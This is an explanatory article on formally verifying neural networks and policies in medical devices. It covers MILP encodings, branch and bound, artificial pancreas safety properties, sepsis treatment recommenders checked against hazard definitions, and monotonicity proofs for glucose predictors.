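# Verifying neural networks in medical devices and clinical decision systems

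## What it means to prove something about a medical neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Medical researchers have built networks that forecast blood glucose, choose doses of insulin or antibiotics, and sort heart traces and scans into normal and abnormal. Developers usually test such a network by running it on patient records held back from training and counting the errors, which checks only the inputs they tried. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, which normally contains infinitely many inputs.

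For an ordinary program, a proof can cover everything the program is meant to do, as Alan Turing's 1949 proof did for a routine that computes factorials. Albarghouthi points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that nobody can do the same for a network that recognises cats, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat. The same problem arises with tumours, so a proof about a network that detects them can only rule out particular kinds of bad behaviour. Each property to be proved has a precondition, which specifies the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which the outputs must satisfy. An input that meets the precondition but whose output breaks the postcondition is a counterexample. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who consider writing the right property harder than checking it.

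### Three jobs and three properties

The networks in the medical cases predict a number, output a dose, or classify. As an example of the first kind, Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, in *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks*, trained small networks to forecast glucose half an hour ahead from three hours of glucose and insulin records. A network that classifies computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score.

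The artificial pancreas combines prediction and dosing to treat type 1 diabetes, in which the body has lost the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets tissues take glucose out of the blood. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm computes a dose, and a pump infuses it. The pump delivers a slow background supply (basal insulin) and larger single doses to cover meals (boluses), with the goal of keeping glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Glucose above 180 does most of its damage over years, to the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart. Below 70, the brain runs short of fuel, and a sleeping patient can have a seizure or die the same night. Kushner, Bequette and colleagues, in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, compare a pump that gives only insulin to a car with an accelerator and no brakes. Insulin infused under the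 skin reaches its peak effect after about 75 minutes and keeps working for three to five hours. The pump cannot remove it, so after an overdose it can only stop delivering more while the liver releases glucose. Most current systems are hybrids, which adjust insulin automatically but still require the user to announce meals, as Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues describe in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (2026).

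For a predictor, the natural property is monotonicity: raising one input can move the output in one direction only. Write f(g, u) for the glucose forecast from recent readings g and insulin u. The property is then

for all g, and all u ≥ u′: f(g, u) ≤ f(g, u′)

Monotonicity here means that more insulin never raises predicted glucose. A controller that relied on a forecast without this property might add insulin to raise low glucose. Checking monotonicity requires comparing two runs of the same network, which has been awkward for verification tools. Verification researchers hold an annual competition with a shared language for stating problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this language could not express properties that apply one network several times until a new version came out this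 year.

A dosing network needs a property of controller and patient together over time, known as closed-loop safety. Let x_t be the patient's state at step t, including glucose G(x_t) and the insulin still active in the body. The network N turns the sensor readings m_t into a dose u_t = N(m_t). A patient model F, a set of equations standing in for the patient's response, gives the next state x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t, d_t), where d_t collects disturbances such as meals and exercise. A typical safety property is

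for all starting states x_0 in X, all disturbances d_t in D, and all t ≤ T: G(x_t) ≥ 70

The choice of the sets X and D matters a great deal. Kushner and colleagues warn that no current algorithm is likely to keep glucose in range under all circumstances, since a meal or a run can push it out of range faster than insulin acts. They therefore attach a usage scenario to each property. One scenario has a first meal of 50 to 150 grams of carbohydrate within the first hour, a second of at most 40 grams between three and five hours, and a sensor error of at most 20 mg/dL. They also write conditional rules that a controller could plausibly meet, such as a rule that whenever glucose falls to 70 mg/dL, the pump delivers no insulin until glucose has stayed above 70 for ten minutes.

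Classifiers get local robustness: the answer stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of one given input. Let a be a recording or image with label c, let f_j be the network's score for label j, and let ε be the distance. The usual form, which Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) give in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, is

for all x with |x_i − a_i| ≤ ε for every i, and all j ≠ c: f_c(x) > f_j(x)

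Every pixel or sample may shift by up to ε, simultaneously and in any combination. Because the property is local, each proof covers only the inputs around one recording, so a thousand patients need a thousand proofs. If c is the network's own answer and not a confirmed diagnosis, a network that misreads a scan can still satisfy the property by giving the same wrong answer for all the neighbouring scans.

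### Turning a network into inequalities

Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. The most convenient one for verification is the ReLU, h = max(0, z). The neuron is off and outputs 0 when z is negative, and is on and outputs z when z is positive. Weighted sums are linear, so the only nonlinearity is the switch between off and on at zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs.

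Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers, can represent the kink exactly. The encoding gives each neuron one binary variable δ, equal to 1 when the neuron is on, and uses a constant M at least as large as |z| can ever get:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ M·δ
- h ≤ z + M·(1 − δ)

When δ = 0, the first and third lines force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When δ = 1, the second and fourth force h = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. In each case, M is large enough that the remaining line has no effect. Writing these four lines for every neuron, together with the weighted sums, reproduces the network's behaviour exactly.

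To prove a property, the analyst adds its negation as a constraint and has a solver look for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any such values are a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exist, the property holds for every input in the set.

### An example with two neurons

Take a toy predictor with a single input, insulin u between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(u), h2 = ReLU(u − 0.6), y = 150 − 20·h1 + 30·h2

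Here y is predicted glucose in mg/dL, and the claim to prove is y ≤ 155.

The fast method bounds each neuron separately. Since u runs from 0 to 1, h1 lies in [0, 1] and h2 in [0, 0.4]. The lowest output these ranges allow is 150 − 20 + 0 = 130 and the highest is 150 − 0 + 12 = 162, so the bound is [130, 162] and the proof fails. But no dose can produce an output of 162, because that would require both h1 = 0, which happens only at u = 0, and h2 = 0.4, which happens only at u = 1.

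The exact method tracks that connection. The first neuron never switches off in this range, so h1 equals u and only h2 needs to be split into two cases. When h2 is off, u is at most 0.6 and y = 150 − 20u, which falls from 150 to 138. When h2 is on, u is at least 0.6 and y = 132 + 10u, which rises from 138 to 142. The true range is therefore [138, 150], and the claim holds with a margin of 5 mg/dL.

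In the second half of that calculation, between u = 0.6 and u = 1, the forecast rises as insulin rises. The network therefore fails monotonicity, with the doses 0.6 and 1 as a counterexample, and the proof that its forecast never exceeds 155 does not reveal this failure.

The example also shows why M must be chosen carefully. The weighted sum u − 0.6 runs from −0.6 to 0.4, so M = 0.6 is enough. With M = 0.3, the inequalities would have no solution for any dose below 0.3 or above 0.9, and the resulting "proof" would omit those doses without warning. M = 1000 is safe but slow. MILP solvers begin by letting δ take fractional values, and with such a large M, this first estimate allows a forecast of about 15,000 mg/dL. Dutta and colleagues, who use the same encoding with the meaning of 0 and 1 swapped, note that M often determines how well the solver performs and recommend computing tight values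 from the network's own bounds.

### Avoiding the full list of patterns

Splitting one neuron gave two cases, and each further neuron that can be either on or off may double the count. So n such neurons give up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is 65,536 for sixteen neurons and roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ for three hundred. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. It still verified several properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, an order of magnitude beyond earlier work.

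Reluplex is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers can be satisfied. It starts from a trial assignment that may violate some constraints and repairs the linear ones with the simplex algorithm, the standard procedure for linear programs. During these repairs, a neuron's output may temporarily not match the value its input should produce. Reluplex corrects these neurons one by one. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when the same neuron repeatedly needs correction, so many neurons never need splitting.

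Branch and bound starts by computing a quick over-estimate of the output across the whole input set. If the over-estimate is within the limit, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem in two, either by fixing one neuron as on in one part and off in the other or by halving the range of an input, and bounds each part again. It discards any part whose bound is within the limit, along with every pattern inside it, and stops if it finds a concrete input that breaks the property. In the toy example, the over-estimate of 162 exceeds the limit, but after one split both parts are within it. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex is a special case of this scheme. In their experience, halving input ranges works well for networks with few inputs, while splitting on neurons works better for networks with many, such as image classifiers.

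All methods that search in this way are complete, or exact, meaning that given enough time they either prove the property or return a real counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster, but it over-estimates the network's possible outputs, so it may fail to prove a true property. Bounding h1 and h2 separately was an incomplete method, so its failure was not evidence that any dose leads to a forecast above 155.

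A better incomplete method replaces the bent graph of each undecided ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it. For h2, the top edge of the triangle is the line 0.4u, so y is at most 150 − 20u + 12u = 150 − 8u, which never exceeds 150. This proves the claim without splitting. It also recovers the exact range, because only one neuron is undecided; with many undecided neurons, small errors add up. Modern complete verifiers use similar fast bounds inside branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, does so on graphics processors and switches to MILP for smaller networks.

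In practice, though, a complete verifier often runs out of time, and then the user has neither a proof nor a counterexample. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that with the plain MILP encoding, even strong commercial solvers generally return inaccurate bounds when hundreds of neurons are undecided.

A proof may also fail to carry over to the device, because most verifiers treat weights and signals as real numbers, while a device computes with finite precision and rounds at every step. Albarghouthi notes that a solver can model machine arithmetic bit by bit, but this takes more computation. The competition's earlier rules created a related problem by accepting counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance. In principle, one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample to the same property could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened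 the rules for 2026 but concede that cases very close to the boundary can still change with the details of execution. Rounding is unlikely to threaten a margin of 5 mg/dL in a two-neuron network, but it could overturn a result with no margin.

### The network, the model and the patient

A proof of monotonicity or local robustness concerns only the network. Because all the weights are known, the network in the proof is the same one that runs in the device, apart from rounding, at least until someone retrains it.

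Proving that a closed-loop device is safe requires a model of the patient, who is part of the loop. The best-known such model is the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a replacement for animal trials of insulin controllers. Its equations have nearly 40 parameters per patient. Kushner and colleagues call fitting them to a real individual an ill-posed problem, since some parameters vary over time and others require invasive tracer studies to measure. A theorem about this simulator would therefore hold for its virtual patients, but not necessarily for real ones.

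Fitting a simpler model to each patient's own records makes the analysis more specific to that patient but limits what it can guarantee. Kushner and colleagues describe a MILP analysis, based on overnight data from nearly 50 patients, of a conventional, non-neural insulin controller. Each fitted model gives an interval for future glucose at 99% confidence, and combining five of them gives at least 95% confidence. The optimisation over those intervals is exact, but the true glucose may fall outside them up to one time in twenty, and the models do not cover meals or exercise.

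Simulators are also used for a weaker kind of check, which can look like proof in a table of results. In another study of the same type of controller, a search program varied meals, boluses and sensor errors to try to produce unsafe behavior in simulation. It found runs in which glucose rose above 300 mg/dL and runs in which the pump kept delivering insulin at 90 mg/dL or below, but none in which glucose fell below 70 mg/dL. That last result is encouraging, but it isn't proof, because the program ran only a limited number of simulations.

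Clinical evidence comes from real patients, so it reflects physiology that the equations leave out. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (Kitsios and Trakatelli, 2026) reviews trials and observational studies. It reports that time in range, the share of time that glucose lies between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose by 7 to 21 percentage points, or 1.7 to 5.1 hours a day, without more hypoglycaemia. A proof about a network could not have established this improvement. But these are averages for the patients who took part, and a trial of ordinary size could easily miss a rare combination of readings at which a dosing network outputs a dose ten times too large.

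## What clinicians want ruled out: a sepsis treatment recommender

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and blood pressure often falls. Intensive-care doctors raise it with intravenous fluids, which increase the volume of blood in circulation, and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little of either can leave the organs without enough blood. Excess fluid builds up in the tissues and makes organ failure more likely, while too much vasopressor can raise blood pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. Decades of research have not settled the right balance, and doctors looking at the same patient choose widely different doses.

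The AI Clinician, a program that a group at Imperial College London published in 2018, recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. The group built it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose the actions that earn the highest total reward. The reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not. The training data came from 17,083 intensive-care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, with each record cut into four-hour blocks. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) explains that a clustering algorithm then sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups, called states, and a second algorithm worked out which of 25 treatments (five fluid levels combined with five vasopressor levels) most reduced mortality in each state. The software finds the state that best matches the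 patient and recommends the treatment for that state. The policy, or the rule that leads from patient to treatment, is therefore a lookup table with 750 rows, not a neural network.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested this policy's recommendations for recorded patients against written safety requirements. Such tests are not a proof about a neural network or about patients outside the records. But to write the requirements, clinicians had to turn their worries into numerical conditions, and a proof needs the same conditions.

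### Four dangerous decisions

The developers had already restricted the AI Clinician to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors in the training data had chosen the recommended treatment. The restriction keeps out very rare decisions, but a common decision can also be dangerous. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a post by two members of the safety team, explains that the system had no hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous choices.

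Doctors have no agreed standard for these doses, and no good simulator exists for finding the limits safely, so the team used clinical opinion and the literature to pick extreme cases of too much or too little of each drug. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries. CVP is central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, which roughly indicates how full the circulation is. Both are in mm Hg.

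| Hazard | Patient | Decision | Decision points with such a patient | Share where doctors made this decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluids at 20 mL/h or less | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Vasopressor overdose | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Fluids withheld | MAP 55 or below, CVP 5 or below | No fluids | 661 | 53.8% |
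| Fluid overload | MAP 75 or above, CVP 15 or above, more than 10 litres of fluid retained | Fluids above 240 mL/h | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The last column may include deliberate decisions as well as mistakes, so it is not an error rate. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients with less organ failure, so they may have judged that these patients could tolerate it. The records probably also include some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, although the team tried to exclude them. Doctors may also choose high doses of vasopressors, for instance after a brain haemorrhage, when an unusually high blood pressure can keep blood flowing through narrowed arteries.

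The AI Clinician chose the hazardous option less often than the doctors for untreated low pressure, vasopressor overdose and fluid overload. For withheld fluids, which had only 661 relevant decision points, the difference was not statistically significant. The article plots these rates for a range of pressure thresholds because doctors have no agreed cut-off for low or high pressure. It gives numbers only for the four hazards together. Out of 984,269 decision points, the doctors made a hazardous decision at 21,489 (2.2%) and the AI Clinician at 20,079. The significance test treats decisions as independent, although many come from the same patient, so it probably overstates the certainty of the differences.

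### What a penalty changed

The original reward depended only on whether the patient survived. The team then changed it to also subtract 30 points, a figure found by trial and error, whenever a recorded decision met one of the hazard definitions. It retrained the system with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action from past decisions and their outcomes. The new policy made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12% fewer than the doctors and about 6% fewer than the original AI Clinician. It recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, possibly to correct low blood pressure that the earlier policy would have left untreated.

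Festor and colleagues also estimated how well each policy would perform, by giving weight to recorded cases in which the doctors did what the policy would have done. The median value was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. They expected the retrained policy to score lower because its reward includes penalties that the original reward did not. These values should not be read as survival rates. If the study kept the original scale, on which survival earns 100 and death −100, the doctors' score of 0 would mean that half their patients died, but Komorowski and colleagues report an actual mortality of 22.5% in their data.

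Nearly 19,000 hazardous recommendations remained, on the same records the team had used for training. A penalty makes a decision less attractive but does not forbid it. The lookup table is probably another reason. The hazards depend on a patient's own blood pressure, but the table recommends the same treatment for everyone in a state. If one state includes patients with MAPs of 52 and 60, as may happen, the table can't recommend a treatment for the first patient without also recommending it for the second.

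A hard-coded override could eliminate a hazard by checking the patient's blood pressure before showing the recommendation and replacing any dangerous treatment. The proof would take one line, but someone would still have to choose the replacement dose, and the override would also apply to patients whose doctors had good reasons for an unusual treatment.

### One hazard as a formula

Take untreated low pressure. Let x be the patient's measurements, v(x) the recommended vasopressor dose and q(x) the recommended fluid rate in mL/h. Ruling the hazard out means proving that

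for all x in P: if MAP(x) < 55, then v(x) > 0 or q(x) > 20

where P is the set of plausible patients. The study looked for counterexamples among the 29,089 recorded decision points with a MAP below 55. A verifier would have to cover all of P, and for that it needs a description of P and a policy in a form that a solver can handle. The study supplied neither.

Without a good description of P, the solver may return a "patient" whose mean blood pressure is higher than the peak pressure of each heartbeat, which is impossible. If the bounds on P are too tight, the proof leaves out real patients, most likely the sickest. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) adds a guardian mechanism to a sepsis policy, intended to keep it among patient conditions that the clinical data cover. Such a boundary could serve as P if someone wrote it as constraints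 that a solver accepts.

The policy itself would have been the easier part, because a lookup table is simpler to verify than a neural network. Clustering gives each state k a centre c_k, and a patient belongs to the state with the nearest centre. The condition that x is at least as close to c_k as to another centre c_j works out as

2(c_j − c_k)·x ≤ |c_j|² − |c_k|²

which is linear in x. Each state is therefore a region bounded by at most 749 such inequalities. For every state whose treatment is "little or nothing", a solver adds MAP(x) < 55 and the limits of P, and checks whether any x satisfies them all. If P is also linear, this takes at most 750 linear programs, with no neurons to split.

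For a network that scores all 25 treatments, the solver needs the network's MILP encoding plus 24 inequalities requiring a given dangerous treatment to score at least as high as each of the others. It repeats the search for every dangerous treatment.

### A neural sepsis policy checked state by state

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies formal verification to a neural network that recommends sepsis treatments and has four layers of 512 neurons. The patient model, built from about 17,000 patient records, has 717 states and a probability for each move between states under each of 25 treatments. The tool, COOL-MC, runs the network once on every state that a patient can reach and records the treatment selected. These treatment choices and the patient model together form a chain of states with known probabilities, which a model checker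 uses to compute the exact probability of an outcome.

Under the trained network, 87.51% of modelled patients survive. That equals the best result any policy could achieve in this model, while the worst policy gives 63.3%. These figures are exact for the model, but the analysis checks the network only at each patient group's average measurements. If a group has an average MAP of 57, the analysis does not show how the network would treat a member whose MAP is 54. Proving the formula above would require checking the whole region around each average.

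The analysis revealed a weakness that the survival figure does not show. In 93.4% of states, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours influenced the network's choice more than any other input. Gross suggests that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. He also notes that the tool could compute how often the policy withholds vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, but he gives no figure for it.

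In the same model, no policy can bring the chance of entering a low-pressure state (the lowest quarter of mean pressures) below 52.7%. Every policy would therefore violate a requirement that pressure never fall low. A policy can, however, satisfy a rule about how it responds when pressure is low, and the four hazards all have this form.

Researchers who set limits on the patient's condition also disagree about where to put them. Blood lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen, and two recent papers use it as a safety measure. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets the limit for sepsis at 8.5 mmol/L. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula for a different group of patients, with a penalty that starts at 2.0 mmol/L. A proof that lactate stays under 8.5 would not show that it stays under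 2.0. Both limits apply to the patient's condition after treatment, so a proof for either would also need a patient model.

### From clinical concern to property

The same translation works for other worries about medical networks. The examples below are for sepsis.

| Clinical concern | Property type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose | Limit on the output under a stated condition; closed-loop safety if the worry is the effect over time | If MAP is above 95, the vasopressor dose is at most 0.65 µg/kg/min |
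| Abrupt dose change | Limit on the difference between successive outputs | The vasopressor dose changes by no more than a set amount per step |
| Wrong direction of response | Monotonicity | With all else equal, a lower MAP never leads to a lower vasopressor dose |
| Missed event | Required label under a stated condition, or local robustness around confirmed cases | The alarm sounds for every input close to a confirmed case of sepsis |
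| Sensitivity to how a measurement was taken | Local robustness, with the distance set to the measurement error | A shift of 5 mm Hg in MAP does not change the treatment |

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) treated sudden changes in vasopressor dose as a major hazard and redesigned a deep reinforcement learning model to reduce them. If the previous dose is one of the network's inputs, a verifier can compare it directly with the new one. Otherwise the verifier has to compare two runs of the network, and someone must specify how much a patient's measurements can change between runs.

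Clinicians may also reasonably ask that measurement error not change the recommended treatment. A pressure sensor mounted 10 cm too low, for example, reads 7 or 8 mm Hg too high. But a policy that chooses among 25 treatments has to switch from one to another somewhere, and for patients near a switching point, an error of that size will change the recommendation. The useful result is therefore a list of the patients whose recommendation would stay the same.

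Missed events are even harder to rule out, because sepsis, like a tumour, has no mathematical definition. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, had a sensitivity of 33% in an independent evaluation, meaning it missed two in three cases. A proof of local robustness around the cases it caught would not have revealed the missed ones, which were found by counting cases in real patients.

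Verifying an input-output property also can't show that a recommender benefits patients, and the clinical evidence of benefit is thin so far. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists several sepsis systems that their developers evaluated only on past records, mostly in four-hour steps. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a May 2026 review, finds that most of the evidence is retrospective and calls for prospective studies focused on safety.

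The system's inputs omit some of what clinicians need to know. For example, electronic records do not capture the fluid patients lose through sweat and breath. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* warns that a system may therefore recommend more fluid when the doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. The policy could make this mistake even if it satisfied every formula in the table.

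Clinicians also want to know when to distrust a recommendation. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) attaches confidence bounds to its assessments of treatments. Such confidence is calibrated only if recommendations marked 90% certain are right about nine times in ten, and checking this requires outcomes from many patients. In sepsis it is often unclear what "right" means, because nobody knows how the same patient would have done on another dose.

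For now, the main safeguard is the doctor who reads the recommendation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested this safeguard in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025). They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward and showed them invented recommendations, some deliberately dangerous. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

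## A glucose predictor that must not say insulin raises glucose

Doctors disagree about the right doses in sepsis, but they agree that more insulin lowers blood glucose when everything else is equal. Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, checked whether networks trained on patients' records always predict this. Two of their three networks did not, although they were about as accurate as the third. This matters because some artificial pancreas designs choose a dose by comparing such a network's forecasts for several candidate doses.

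### How the wrong association gets into the records

People with type 1 diabetes commonly take a large bolus of insulin just before eating. The food starts to raise glucose soon afterwards, but the insulin takes 60 to 120 minutes to visibly lower it. So for the first hour, the record shows a large dose followed by rising glucose. The meal explains the rise, but patients log meals unreliably, so many predictors are given the insulin doses and glucose readings without the meals.

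Suppose a patient at 110 mg/dL takes 5 units (U) of insulin with dinner and is at 170 an hour later. On another evening the same patient skips dinner, takes no bolus and stays at 110. A predictor that fits both evenings has learned that insulin raises glucose by 12 mg/dL per unit. It will also do well on the next dinner, because the patient's habits stay the same, so testing on held-out records can't expose the mistake.

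A controller that acts on such forecasts could add insulin when glucose is low. It could also get caught in a feedback loop, in which each dose raises the forecast and the controller responds with more insulin.

### Three networks, one set of records

Kushner and colleagues used glucose-sensor and pump records from the observation period of a clinical trial. The participants were 11 to 57 years old and contributed about 38 days of data each. The paper reports 24 participants in one sentence and 29 in the next.

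The team removed stretches of data in which a meal fell between the inputs and the time of the forecast. This should have weakened the false association, but it relied on participants logging their meals. They logged 211 meals and snacks on average, with a standard deviation of 181.5, so some probably logged very few. The remaining data may also have included meals eaten during the half hour of inputs.

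Each network takes seven glucose readings and seven insulin doses, at five-minute intervals from 30 minutes ago to the present, and forecasts glucose 60 minutes ahead. The three differ in how they handle insulin:

- M1 is an ordinary network with two layers of eight ReLU neurons.
- M2 splits the first layer, so that some neurons receive only glucose and the others only insulin. The second layer combines them. Dutta and colleagues had proposed this structure to imitate physiological models, which first work out how much insulin is still active.
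- M3 has the same split and also restricts the signs of its weights. Weights from the insulin inputs to the first layer must be zero or negative, and weights in the second layer and the output must be zero or positive. Whenever a training step gives a weight the wrong sign, the procedure resets it to zero.

The team compared all three with a forecast that glucose will not change. The error in the table is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which gives extra weight to large misses.

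| Predictor | RMSE at 60 minutes (mg/dL) | Forecasts within 20% of the true value | Can more insulin raise the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, ordinary | 46 | 63% | Yes |
| M2, split first layer | 47 | 62% | Yes |
| M3, split with sign limits | 46 | 61% | No |
| No-change forecast | 56 | 58% | No, because it ignores insulin |

On accuracy alone, a developer would have no reason to prefer M3.

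### Two copies of the same network

For a smooth function, one could prove monotonicity by showing that the derivative with respect to each dose is never positive. A ReLU network has kinks where it has no derivative, so the team used a definition based on small steps, δ-monotonicity. Let g be the glucose readings, u the seven doses, and u + s·e_j the same doses with s extra units at position j. The network f is δ-monotonically decreasing in dose j over a set of inputs D if

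for all (g, u) in D, and all s from 0 to δ with (g, u + s·e_j) also in D: f(g, u + s·e_j) ≤ f(g, u)

The team set δ to 0.1 U, the upper end of the background doses in the data. Steps this small are enough because they add up to larger increases. Going from 1 U to 3 U, for example, takes twenty steps of 0.1 U, and if none of them raises the forecast, the whole increase doesn't either. The definition is weaker than ordinary monotonicity only when the permitted doses have gaps wider than δ.

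The property compares two forecasts for the same patient, so subtracting the range of possible forecasts from itself is not enough to verify it. The toy predictor from the first section has forecasts between 138 and 150 mg/dL, so the subtraction gives a difference anywhere from −12 to 12 mg/dL, which doesn't show whether the property holds.

Kushner and colleagues instead placed two copies of the network side by side. Both copies receive the same glucose readings and the same doses, except that the second copy gets ε more insulin at position j, with ε between 0 and δ. The quantity of interest is the difference between their outputs:

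z = f(g, u + ε·e_j) − f(g, u)

A MILP solver then maximizes z, using the encoding from the first section for the neurons of both copies. If the maximum is zero or less, the network is δ-monotone in that dose. If it is positive, the solution is a counterexample consisting of one glucose history and two insulin histories. For the toy predictor with δ = 0.1, the maximum is 1 mg/dL, which occurs at any starting dose from 0.6 to 0.9.

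To keep the solver from returning impossible patients, the team set four limits on the inputs:

- Every glucose reading lies between 40 and 400 mg/dL, the range of the sensor.
- Consecutive readings, five minutes apart, differ by at most 25 mg/dL.
- The dose under test lies between 0 and 5 U.
- Each of the other six doses is at most 0.1 U, because two boluses within half an hour would be unusual.

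They repeated the maximisation for each of the seven dose positions. Because of the fourth limit, the check misses cases where extra background insulin is given a few minutes after a bolus.

### Violations on real glucose readings

M1 and M2 both failed. In the worst case, adding 0.1 U to the dose given 15 minutes earlier raised M2's forecast by almost 25 mg/dL, or about 250 mg/dL per unit. In most adults a unit of insulin lowers glucose by some tens of mg/dL over several hours, so M2 got both the direction and the size of the effect wrong. The solver found no violation in M3 at any position.

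One counterexample for M2 had glucose readings of 176, 151, 176, 151, 127, 102 and 77 mg/dL. The first few zigzag by 25 mg/dL, the most the limits allow. A clinician could reasonably object that patients hardly ever have readings like these, and that a flaw that appears only on invented histories may not matter. Tighter limits would not easily solve this, because linear inequalities are a poor way to describe a realistic glucose trace.

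The team answered the objection by taking the glucose readings from the trial. They extracted 10,800 recorded traces of seven readings each, fixed the glucose inputs to one trace at a time, and let the solver vary only the insulin. The worst violations were nearly as large as before. Here is one for M2:

| Minutes before the forecast | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Forecast for 60 minutes ahead |
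|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded glucose (mg/dL) | 81 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 43 | |
| Insulin, first case (U) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 181.4 |
| Insulin, second case (U) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 207.7 |

The patient is at 43 mg/dL, far below the safe range, and an extra 0.1 U of insulin raises the forecast by 26.3 mg/dL. The solver chose the doses, so this exact combination may never have occurred, but each dose is small and ordinary. The final drop of 29 mg/dL in five minutes exceeds the limit of 25 that the team set for its first analysis. The last reading may therefore be a sensor fault, but a controller would still receive it.

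Fixing the glucose inputs this way works well for detecting faults, but it would be a weaker basis for approving a network, because a result of no violations would apply only to those 10,800 traces.

The violations were also markedly smaller when the team restricted glucose to between 180 and 300 mg/dL, and larger in the normal and low ranges. The training data may explain this difference. About 48% of the readings were above 180, and patients with high glucose often take a correction bolus without eating, so these records show insulin followed by a fall in glucose. Only 6% of the readings were below 70, the range where extra insulin is most dangerous.

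The worst violations stayed the same when the team raised the largest permitted bolus to 10 U, about twice the largest dose in the data. This suggests that they already occur at small doses. Steep changes in glucose contributed for M2. Limiting the change to 15 mg/dL per five minutes reduced M2's worst violation by about 15 mg/dL per 0.1 U, but did not remove it.

### Why M3 does not need the solver

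M3's monotonicity follows from the signs of its weights. Keep the glucose readings fixed and raise any of the doses:

1. Each first-layer neuron on the insulin side computes ReLU(w·u + b), where no entry of w is positive. The weighted sum falls or stays the same, and a ReLU never turns a fall into a rise, so the neuron's output falls or stays the same.
2. The first-layer neurons on the glucose side do not receive insulin, so their outputs stay the same.
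3. Each second-layer neuron adds up these outputs with weights that are zero or positive. Its output therefore also falls or stays the same.
4. The output neuron does the same with the second layer, so the forecast cannot rise.

The argument does not depend on the limits on glucose or dose, so it also applies to two boluses in half an hour, which the solver's check left out. A short program can confirm the property for a finished network by checking only the signs of the weights. So the solver's result for M3 was guaranteed in advance, provided the training code had reset the weights correctly.

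A proof by design has other practical advantages. If the manufacturer retrains the network under the same sign limits, the new version is also monotone, without another solver run. The proof also holds despite rounding, provided the device does its sums in the same sequence each time, because rounding can make two numbers equal but can't reverse their order.

The sign argument also works regardless of the network's size, whereas the need to verify with a solver can influence the design. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes another glucose predictor, with 36 inputs, whose developers chose only eight neurons in each of two layers because size affects how hard a network is to verify. The sign argument can be applied to any input whose direction of effect is known, such as a risk factor in a heart-disease classifier.

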